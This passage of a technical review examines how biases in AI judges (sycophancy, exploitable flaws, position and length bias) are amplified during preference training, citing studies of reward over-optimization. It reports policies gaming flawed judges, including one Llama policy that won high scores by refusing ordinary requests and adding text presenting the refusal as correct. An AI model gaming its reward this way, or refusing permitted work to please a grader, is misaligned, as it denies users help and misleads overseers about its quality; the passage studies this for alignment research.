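The condition can fail under a weak penalty, because the exponential gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose answers without the behavior all have a reward of 0, while 95% of answers with it have a reward of −0.2 and the other 5% have +1. Answers with the behavior then score 0.14 lower on average. With $\beta$ at 1, the behavior falls from 10% of answers to about 9%. With $\beta$ at 0.2, it rises to 46%, almost entirely because of the few high-scoring answers, and comparing average scores would not reveal this risk.

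Shapira and colleagues then trace the mean gap back to the labels. They study sycophancy in the sense of endorsing a user's false belief, so the relevant pairs contain one answer that endorses the belief and one that corrects it. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned reward favors endorsement exactly when the endorsing answer's log-odds of winning, averaged over these pairs, are positive. Endorsement can win most verdicts and still fail this condition. If it wins 55% of verdicts on nine pairs out of ten and 10% on the last, it wins slightly more than half of all verdicts, but its average log-odds are slightly negative and the learned reward favors correction.

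To see how common such gaps are, the researchers took factual questions from a public sycophancy test and added signs that the user held a wrong belief. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Because the model was told which kind of answer to write, this figure describes how the reward models score answers, not the share of prompts on which a policy would drift.

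Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction in a second experiment. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap, which they had measured on one model's answers, and applied best-of-n sampling with a different model. As $n$ grew, sycophantic answers won more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative one. They also propose a reward penalty to cancel the drift but have not tried it in training.

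Shapira and colleagues write about human annotators, but their covariance result applies unchanged to AI judges because it takes the reward as given, whoever supplied it. The step from labels to reward also applies if the judge's verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A judge that always gives the same verdict on a pair may not fit that formula, since a win probability of 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds. The 30 to 40% was measured on particular reward models and is weak evidence about any given AI judge. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for AI feedback, which could avoid annotators' biases, but their theorem implies that this works only if the AI judge's reward has no such gap.

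### Which flaw a policy exploits first

A judge usually has several flaws, but a policy can earn reward only from those its own answers trigger. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether a developer can predict which flaw a policy will exploit. They used GRPO to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems with known answers. The only reward was the judge's verdict of right or wrong, while a hidden automatic checker recorded whether the answers were correct. The seven judges included one with 0.5 billion parameters, four the same size as the policy, and the largest, with 35 billion.

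Such judges sometimes accept answers that contain no solution at all. Lyu and colleagues collected 14 patterns of such empty answers. Before training, they measured how often the starting policy wrote each pattern and how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They call the product of these two rates the pattern's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the 256 answers in a training step gives the expected number of empty answers with that pattern that the judge will reward per step.

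The untrained policy almost never wrote these patterns, with 19 cases in 174,760 answers. So Lyu and colleagues added them through a short round of fine-tuning, with each pattern in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and rotated the rates so that a pattern's frequency was unrelated to the judge's bias toward it. They counted a pattern as exploited if the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and still got the judge's approval rose by at least 5 percentage points, and the increase held at the next check.

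The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it started with the one that had the highest exposure. That first pattern was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of the 12 runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only 2. In 5 runs it was neither. Exposure also predicted the timing, since the policy took about twice as many steps to exploit a pattern with half the exposure. But exposure didn't predict later changes, and in several runs the policy switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

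All 12 cases were on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no pattern took hold, even at exposures well above the level that was enough on hard ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain the difference. The vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and almost two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. But the two sets of problems came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

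Lyu and colleagues tried a refined score as well:

$$\frac{\hat p\,(f - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is how often the policy writes the pattern, $f$ is how often the judge accepts it, and $q_0$ is the share of all the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts. The numerator is exactly the covariance between writing the pattern and being rewarded, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the reward. So the score is Shapira and colleagues' covariance for a strong penalty, adjusted for GRPO's scaling. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A pattern that the judge accepts less often than it accepts the policy's ordinary answers has a negative score, so training should suppress it.

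Judge size was a poor predictor of safety. The 0.5-billion-parameter judge, which specialized in checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Two related judges had 1.5 billion parameters each. Policies exploited the one with higher accuracy on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three of its hard-problem runs, and the other in one run.

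Because the patterns were planted, these runs provide only limited evidence about ordinary training. Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs. Six further runs used only two patterns, at 3 to 3.8% of the examples, and in all six, exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy exploited first. All the runs used a single small policy, 300 training steps and no KL penalty.

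### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

If a policy keeps climbing a flawed reward, its real quality can start to fall while its score still improves. Researchers call this reward over-optimization. Gao and colleagues measured it with a reward model of 6 billion parameters in the place of human annotators. Its labels trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each of these. Quality according to the large model first rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling the gain followed

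$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $c$ are fitted constants. By this formula the gain peaks at $d = a/2c$ and has vanished at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the second $d$, so the decline is more gradual. Smaller reward models had lower peaks. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same distance.

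Simple noise can't produce this decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's score is the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the score, though more slowly. The decline therefore requires either noise that isn't normally distributed or errors that depend on the answer, and optimization favors answers with those errors.

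More labels extend the useful range, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Beyond $K \approx \log M$, moving the policy further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimization. A hundred times as many labels extends that limit by only 4.6 nats. The formula fitted experiments in which Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels of a 70-billion-parameter reward model. In both the theory and the experiments, the labels' only errors were random. A limit calculated this way is therefore probably too generous for a biased judge.

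Over-optimization can happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, for DPO and related methods.

### Small judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated this kind of experiment with current language-model judges. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored answers to general prompts from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict those scores. Some of these judges output the score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train three policies, including Llama-3.1-8B, against each kind of judge for up to 1,200 steps.

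Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually reached the top score of 9 from their judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell steeply. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later, but they fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge, which is larger than any of the policies.

Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem, because the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising too, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then quickly. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge earned its high scores by refusing ordinary requests and adding text that presented the refusal as correct. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all 100 answers they inspected, and gpt-oss-120b rewarded it even after they rewrote its instructions to guard against it.

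The strategy worked on a judge with no part in the training as well. On the public benchmark Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the win rates in percent included these:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with an 8B reasoning judge that compares pairs | 90.8 | 86.2 |
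| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a 4B reasoning judge that gives scores | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2 | 38.2 |

The policy trained on paired comparisons used a related strategy that included making up requirements its own answer met. A model with 8 billion parameters matched o3's score on the benchmark.

Liu and colleagues' gold standard, gpt-oss-120b, isn't an independent check, since it supplied both the scores and the reasoning that the small judges learned from. A policy that finds a weakness in one of these judges may well have found one in gpt-oss-120b too. Two of their comparisons suggest this. When reasoning judges learned only from gpt-oss-120b's scores, the policies they trained saw their own gpt-oss-120b scores fall sharply, as happened with judges that didn't reason. The same happened with judges that learned from very short reasoning, though policies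 scored better when the judges learned from longer reasoning.

The judges' agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict any of this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9, but only the first produced the visible collapse.

### When amplification stays small

A strong KL penalty limits the growth of a bias. In the opening example, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 leaves the feature in 13% of answers instead of 69%. But the penalty also divides real quality differences by $\beta$, so it limits improvement too. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty in reinforcement learning acted much like stopping early and did not improve quality at a given distance from the starting model. A tight limit may even favor crude habits, since the 2024 work on DPO found that policies with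 a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

How strongly a penalty restrains the model depends on the scale of the reward. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights ($\beta$) from 0.001 to 0.1 with their 14-billion-parameter judge, and none prevented the collapse. GRPO's scaling may explain this. Because GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, a habit that raises an answer's score by one standard deviation adds 1 to the reward, whatever the judge's original scale, and even a $\beta$ of 0.1 only weakly restrains a reward of that size.

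Rarity also protects a policy, but mainly by delaying the habit. When $b/\beta$ is 3, a feature in 0.1% of answers reaches only 2%. But if the developer makes the trained policy the new reference and repeats the process, the same factor applies again, and the share rises to 29% after one repeat and 89% after two. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation within 300 steps when they left out the planted patterns, but that may have been too few steps, since Liu and colleagues' policies needed at least 700 before their scores rose sharply.

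Stopping early avoids most of the damage if the developer knows when to stop. The training judge's score can't show when, because it keeps rising after quality starts to fall. In Liu and colleagues' runs with reasoning judges, the much larger model's score also rose, and only reading the answers revealed the problem.

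## Position bias: when the order of two answers decides the label

Many judges that compare two answers favor one because of whether it comes first or second. The policy can't inherit this preference directly, because it writes only one answer to a prompt. A reward model can't learn it either, because it scores each answer alone. The exception is a model that learns to write verdicts itself, because its prompts do contain two slots. Otherwise, the bias's effect on the policy depends on which answers the developer put in which slot.

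Suppose a judge picks the first answer on 30% of pairs, whatever the answers contain, and picks the better answer on 90% of the rest. If a coin toss sets the order of each pair, the better answer comes first in half of that 30%, so the judge is right by luck on 15% of all pairs. It is right on merit on another 63%, which makes its accuracy 78%. Because the order is random, the verdicts based on position don't favor any feature of an answer and only add noise. They reduce the judge's accuracy from 40 points above chance to 28, so by the flip formula a close pair needs about twice as many labels.

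If the answers come from two equally good models, A and B, and the developer's script always puts A's answer first, accuracy is still 78%, but A wins 65% of the comparisons: all of the 30% decided by order and half of the other 70%. If A's answers have headings and B's don't, training on these labels rewards headings. A 65% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.62, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the ideal policy multiplies the odds of answers like A's by nearly 500. A would win most comparisons even if its answer were better in only about a quarter of them.

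When both answers are samples from the same policy, their order means nothing, so a script that never shuffles them does no harm. Shuffling matters when the answers come from different sources, such as an old model and a new one, or a draft and its revision. Public datasets can have the same problem. RewardBench stores the winning answer first in every pair, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, shuffled the answers within each pair before testing judges on them. Without shuffling, the judge in the example would appear to be 93% accurate, and a judge with the opposite position preference only 63%.

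### How to measure it

The basic test shows the judge each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported how often judges picked the same answer both times, and most of those judges favored the first position. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, call the share of pairs on which a judge picks the same answer both times position consistency. Low consistency doesn't always mean position bias, because a judge that picks at random is consistent on only half the pairs without preferring either position.

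Shi and colleagues therefore added two measures. Repetition stability is the average share of verdicts that match the most common one when the judge gets an identical prompt several times. If it is high, chance can't explain why verdicts change after a swap. Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias, from −1 (always the first answer) to 1 (always the second). Their formula for it looks elaborate:

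$$\mathrm{PF}_{\mathrm{raw}} = n_2 \cdot \frac{n_2}{n_1+n_2} - n_1 \cdot \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

$n_1$ is the number of inconsistent pairs on which the judge favored the first slot, and $n_2$ is the number on which it favored the second. The right-hand side simplifies to $n_2 - n_1$, so after rescaling, the measure is the difference between the two counts as a share of all pairs. If the judge in the example always gives the same answer to identical prompts, it has a stability of 1, a consistency of 0.70 and a fairness of −0.30.

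Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, instead define position bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first minus its accuracy when that answer comes second. This measure requires human labels. In the example, it equals 93 − 63 = 30 points. The paper also corrects for verdicts that flip at random between identical runs, because these flips shrink the observed gap. With a flip rate of 10%, a true gap of 30 points would look like 24.

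### Which judges have it

Shi and colleagues tested 15 judges on answers from about 40 models, in more than 150,000 comparisons. They used MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and DevBench, a set of software development tasks. These are some of their results (the stability figures are for MT-Bench):

| Judge | Stability | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
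|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The same judge can favor the first answer on one task and the second on another, so a correction that works on chat questions may fail on code. Claude 3 Haiku picked the same winner in both orders on only 23% of DevBench pairs, and nearly all its other verdicts there favored the answer shown second. Llama-3.1-8B is the only judge in the study known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters. Its figures are hard to use because a quarter of its MT-Bench verdicts failed, and it varied so much on identical prompts that order can't explain all of its inconsistency.

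The clearest comparison by size within one family is old. On summaries, Lee and colleagues counted how often each version of PaLM 2, a 2023 model, picked the same slot in both orders:

| Judge | Same slot in both orders | Slot it favored in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, large | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
| PaLM 2, small | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2, extra-small | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

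Lee and colleagues suggest that this bias partly explains why smaller judges agreed less with people. A rough calculation supports this. If the labels on same-slot pairs were no better than coin tosses, the extra-small judge agreed with people on about 79% of the pairs it decided by content, compared with 84% for the large judge. That gap of about 5 points is much smaller than the 15-point gap in overall agreement (the extra-small judge's overall figure was 62.7%), so position bias may explain much of the difference. However, the assumption is crude, and the extra-small judge may have decided only the easier pairs by content.

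Recent measurements on small judges are scarce. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing them each pair of answers in both orders, and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. Qwen 3 8B, the only judge known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters, had the largest bias, at 19.2 points. If there were no ties, the answer in one position won 69% of the comparisons. The judge's verdicts were also almost perfectly repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable too.

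One 8-billion-parameter model can't establish a trend, and among the larger judges size was a poor guide. GPT-5.4 had a bias of 8.3 points and GPT-5.4-mini only 1.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 12.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.2. (Norman and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, including both versions of GPT-5.4, so these figures may not apply with reasoning on.)

The task can affect position bias more than the choice of model does. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But on SummEval, a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 pairs on which Haiku's verdict depended on the order. Haiku chose whichever answer came second both times on 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first both times on one. A developer therefore has to measure the bias on the prompts and answers the judge will label.

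### Close pairs go first

The example used a flat 30% to keep the arithmetic simple. In practice the slot should matter most when there is little else to decide the verdict. The Bradley-Terry formula can express this with one extra term for display order, an extension that *DIAL* (2026) traces back to the 1970s:

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(r_{\text{first}} - r_{\text{second}} + c)$$

The constant $c$ is a bonus for the first slot, or a penalty if it is negative. With $c = 2$ and a random order, the better answer wins this often:

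| Reward gap | Wins without the slot bonus | Wins with it | Labels needed, relative to no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 5.3 times |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 4.4 times |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 1.1 times |

The labels still separate good answers from bad ones, but they are less reliable at separating good answers from slightly better ones. A judge that always outputs its most probable verdict is even less reliable here, because it picks the first answer in every pair with a gap below 2. If the order is random, those labels are random too. A reward model can then learn small differences only indirectly, from comparisons across wider gaps.

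If the order is random, each of these errors does little harm, like other noise on close pairs. If the developer fixes the order by source, the same pairs do more harm, because the judge picks the same source's answer in nearly all of them.

Shi and colleagues found that consistency rises strongly with the quality gap, but part of this result follows from how they measure the gap. They estimate it from a model's win rate against the baseline, and count every inconsistent pair as half a win. Inconsistent verdicts therefore push the win rate toward 50% and the estimated gap toward zero. If a judge is consistent on 60% of a model's pairs, the estimated gap can be at most 0.3, out of a possible 0.5.

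Norman and colleagues avoid that circularity, though their check concerns difficulty rather than closeness. They compared MT-Bench with JudgeBench, whose harder questions have objectively correct answers. The median share of verdicts that changed after a swap rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's share rose from 13% to 38%. Two of the strongest judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed fewer verdicts on JudgeBench.

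Position bias also weakens the effect of a judge's other biases. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open judges on eight benchmarks. Averaging each judge's verdicts over both orders raised mean accuracy from 57.7% to 62.5%, but lowered it from 48.3% to 45.6% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is the worse one. Verdicts based on position are right about half the time. These judges did worse than that when they judged content, because they favored longer answers, so removing the position bias gave their length bias more effect.

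### Ranked lists and rubrics

Some developers ask the judge to rank several answers at once, which takes fewer calls but creates more positions for the judge to favor. A ranking of seven answers yields 21 preference pairs. If the judge ranks an answer at the top only because it was listed first, up to six of those pairs are mislabeled, all in favor of that answer. If the order is random, these errors still cancel out over many prompts, but more slowly than six independent errors would. If the script always lists the models in the same order, the labels consistently favor the models in the positions the judge prefers.

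Shi and colleagues gave four judges lists of three answers and asked for the best, rotating each list so that every answer appeared once in each slot. GPT-3.5-Turbo picked the same winner in every order on 34% of lists, compared with 70% of pairs. For GPT-4o, the figures were 68% of lists and 76% of pairs. Part of any drop comes from the stricter test, since three verdicts have to agree instead of two. Random picks would agree 11% of the time with lists and 50% with pairs. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways to get a ranking, and asking for the ranked list directly produced the most position bias.

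Scoring one answer at a time removes the competing answer, but the prompt may still contain a list of score options. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that judges working from a rubric tend to choose score options at particular positions in it. If a judge chooses the option at one such position for a fixed share of answers, regardless of their content, the bias favors no kind of answer. It does shrink the average score gap between good and bad answers by the same share, much as random errors do.

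### Evidence from trained policies

Lee and colleagues came closest to a training test. They used the extra-small PaLM 2, which chose by position on more than half of all pairs, to label summaries for a policy of its own size. The resulting policy was still useful, since human raters preferred it to its starting point 68% of the time. With the large judge's labels the figure was 71%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

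The reward models' results in that experiment fit the noise account. The one that learned from the extra-small judge agreed with people on 66.4% of test pairs, more than the judge's own 62.7%. The one that learned from the large judge reached 74.2%, less than its judge's 78.0%. The judges and reward models were tested on different pairs, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

However, Lee and colleagues averaged every label over both orders before training, which removes most of the bias, and they did not train a second policy on labels from a single order. Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained policies, using DPO, but they compared a judge's verdicts with labels from a small classifier that reads the judge's internal activations. This difference in labels changes every kind of error at once, not just position bias. Shi and colleagues and Norman and colleagues studied only the judges.

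The difference between random and fixed order is therefore derived from algebra and has not been tested directly on trained policies. In a simple test, a developer could take answers from two models, have one small judge label the same pairs once in random order and once with model A always first, and train two copies of the same policy, one on each set of labels. If the algebra is right, the agreement rates will be about equal when the models are equally good, but only the policy trained on the fixed-order labels will drift toward A's style.

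## Length: how far AI-labeled datasets explain wordy open models

Open models often write longer answers after preference training than before it. A common explanation is that their training data was labeled by language models, and that such judges favor long answers. Unlike a bias toward the answer shown first, a length bias can pass to a model that writes one answer at a time, because every answer has a length.

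If AI-labeled datasets help make open models wordy, the judge should prefer the longer of two equally good answers, and the winning answers in the dataset should be longer than the losing ones. The model should then write longer answers after training on that dataset. This increase should shrink or stop when the labels come from another source, or when long and short answers win equally often.

### UltraFeedback and the models trained on it

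Much of the evidence concerns the public dataset introduced in *UltraFeedback* (2023), a large collection of prompts, each with several models' answers and GPT-4's scores for them. Developers usually train on a reduced version with about 61,000 pairs, each with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer. *Zephyr* (2023) used the dataset to train Mistral-7B. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) used it to train the Tülu 2 models, which start from Llama 2 and have 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. Both used supervised training first, then DPO on UltraFeedback.

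GPT-4 was more capable than any of these policies, so it was not a small judge. These models can therefore show whether AI labels lengthen a policy's answers at all, and whether that requires a weak judge, but not how much a small judge's labels would lengthen them. A small judge with a cruder bias toward long answers could well lengthen them more.

GPT-4's labels reflect much more than length. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on UltraFeedback matched human preferences on 66.8% of pairs, averaged over four preference datasets. On one of the four, WebGPT, which contains long answers to questions, always picking the longer answer matches human preferences on about 56% of pairs.

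*Zephyr* includes an example of its model's answers before and after DPO. A user asks the model to roast them. Before DPO, the model makes five jokes that average 22 words. After DPO, it offers "constructive criticism" instead, and its first two points are 39 and 48 words of advice on creativity and communication skills. The second answer is wordier and also a worse roast, but a single example can't show how much longer the model's answers became on average.

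### Does the judge like length itself?

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) examines what GPT-4 rewards when it picks a longer answer. The researchers had a late-2023 version of GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions, then had the same model compare these answers with its ordinary ones. An instruction that made no difference would score 50%.

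Pasting the same answer three times lowered the win rate below 50%, and so did padding it with broad, unrelated details. Asking for a detailed answer raised the win rate to 65.8%, and asking for a concise one lowered it to 16.0%. Hu and colleagues conclude that longer answers do better because they usually contain more information.

People preferred detailed answers nearly as much as GPT-4 did. In the human study, the detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons and the concise ones won 10.8%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rates were about 4 points higher for the detailed answers and 5 points higher for the concise ones. On these prompts, labels from people would have pushed a policy toward detail about as strongly as labels from GPT-4.

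Hu and colleagues report that, for a prompt asking whether a certain tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer several hundred words long while people preferred the shorter reference answer. A judge that rewards information can still make a policy wordy if it favors detail on questions that need only a line or two.

It is hard to establish that the answers are of equal quality. A detailed answer may be better, so its higher win rate doesn't prove a bias. Adding repetition or irrelevant padding comes closer to changing length alone, and GPT-4 rated both kinds of answer lower. Hu and colleagues also scored the concise, ordinary and detailed answers with ten public reward models, and all ten ranked the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. They call this length bias, but the reward models may also have preferred the detailed answers because they were better.

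Small judges may be less resistant to padding than GPT-4. Mukherjee and Sitaram's open judges, many of them small, often favored longer but worse answers. So this part of the explanation is weak for GPT-4 but more plausible for weaker judges.

### Are the winning answers longer?

In UltraFeedback, winning answers are at most slightly longer than losing ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, plotted the difference in length for each pair. The distribution was roughly bell-shaped, and they describe it as almost unbiased, though they give no mean.

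Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) state in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that winning answers are longer on average. But for one experiment, they drew 27,000 pairs from the dataset in which the shorter answer had won. The dataset has about 61,000 pairs, so the longer answer won at most about 56% of the time.

Optimization can amplify even a 56% win rate for longer answers. If length were the only difference between two answers, the ideal policy with $\beta$ at 0.1 would multiply the odds of the longer one by about 11. The human-labeled WebGPT dataset has nearly the same imbalance, and policies trained on it gave much longer answers.

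A judge can be biased toward length even if the answers it prefers are no longer on average than the ones it rejects. If the shorter answers in a dataset were better on the whole, a fair judge would favor them, while a judge biased toward length would choose long and short answers about equally often. If the preferred answers are longer, that doesn't prove bias either, because stronger models may write answers that are both longer and better.

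### How much longer Tülu 2 writes, and what it gains

The models' answers did get longer after DPO. Hu and colleagues measured answer length and win rate against GPT-4 for all three Tülu 2 models on AlpacaEval, before and after DPO. They also measured win rates against a length-matched reference. For this, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words, and each Tülu 2 answer was compared with the one in its band.

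| Tülu 2 model | Average words | Win rate, ordinary reference | Win rate, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.60% → 8.33% (+4.73) | 5.84% → 9.04% (+3.20) |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.35% → 10.82% (+6.47) | 8.07% → 13.17% (+5.10) |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.34% → 15.67% (+8.33) | 10.94% → 17.90% (+6.96) |

Answers grew by 39% to 45%. Lu and colleagues also found that the 13B model's answers grew, from 262 to 382 tokens. Answers from their own DPO run on the same starting model reached 372 tokens.

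On the log-odds scale, the scale of Bradley-Terry rewards, 53% of DPO's gain remains after matching at 7B, 56% at 13B and 67% at 70B, so length accounts for between a third and nearly half of the gain. Length seems to matter less in percentage points, where 68%, 79% and 84% of the gain remains. But percentage points don't adjust for the different starting win rates, and going from 3.6% to 8.3% is a bigger improvement than gaining the same number of points from a higher start.

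Matching is also coarse, since an answer of 390 words can be compared with a reference of 210. GPT-4 wrote the references, picked the winners and had earlier labeled UltraFeedback, so any remaining gain may partly reflect its other preferences. Still, the comparison shows that the models learned something besides length that GPT-4 prefers from DPO on these labels.

Running DPO on UltraFeedback doesn't always make a model's answers longer. When Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way, its answers averaged 421 tokens before training and 422 after. They attribute this to the extensive preference training Meta had already given the model. Its answers were also longer before training than Tülu 2's were after, so lengthening them further may have had little benefit. The learning rate may also explain the result, since the Llama run's was less than half the Tülu run's.

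### Lengthening without an AI judge

Policies also learn to write longer answers when no AI judge has labeled the data, which is a harder problem for the common explanation. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B policies on three datasets. In WebGPT, people labeled the answers. In Stack, a set of technical questions, the answer with more upvotes is labeled better. In RLCD, a model wrote one answer under instructions meant to make it good and another under instructions meant to make it bad, and the first is automatically labeled better.

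They used both DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy on the scores of a separate reward model. The average answer had this many tokens:

| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Before training | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 68 |

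The dataset with the mildest imbalance toward longer answers produced the largest growth in answer length under both algorithms, so how often the longer answer wins is evidently a poor guide to how much a policy's answers will lengthen. Answers on Stack had less room to grow because they started close to the length limit.

Part of the reason is that the reward models tended to score longer answers higher. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. Singhal and colleagues also tracked how the reward models scored their own training pairs during training. On most pairs, the models gave the preferred and rejected answers nearly the same score. When the scores differed clearly, the longer answer usually scored higher, and most of the models' confident mistakes came from favoring it. Favoring the longer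 answer can dominate a reward model that has learned little else, even though it is right 56% of the time.

To see what the policies had gained apart from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band. On WebGPT, the improvement within bands was only 2% of the total, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers. The share within bands was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

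One experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that scores answers only by length, with the highest score at a target such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. The resulting models beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Training with the real reward models gave 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models, which may favor long answers.

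Answer length alone can't explain the win rate, though. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out padding and repetition, which are far from what the starting model usually writes, and so pushes the policy to lengthen its answers by describing more.

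Lu and colleagues also got long answers from a model trained on human labels. They trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, and its answers averaged 250 tokens with a cutoff at 256. Some of that length may come from a weak model failing to stop, since they always took its most probable next token, which often makes small models repeat themselves.

The length of a model's answers seems to depend more on what the labels reward than on who gives them. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply, and when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on labels for harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores fell slightly as answers got longer, with a correlation of about −0.3. PPO against that reward model didn't lengthen the policy's answers.

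*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes runaway length to a biased reward model combined with too little regularization, meaning too weak a penalty on the policy for drifting from its starting model. Singhal and colleagues' results partly support this. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty cut the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but it made little difference on Stack and made the RLCD answers slightly longer. On all three datasets, the policy trained with the heavier penalty lost more comparisons than it won against the one trained with the usual penalty.

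### Training on balanced lengths

If the dataset's composition makes answers grow longer, balancing the dataset should help. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference.

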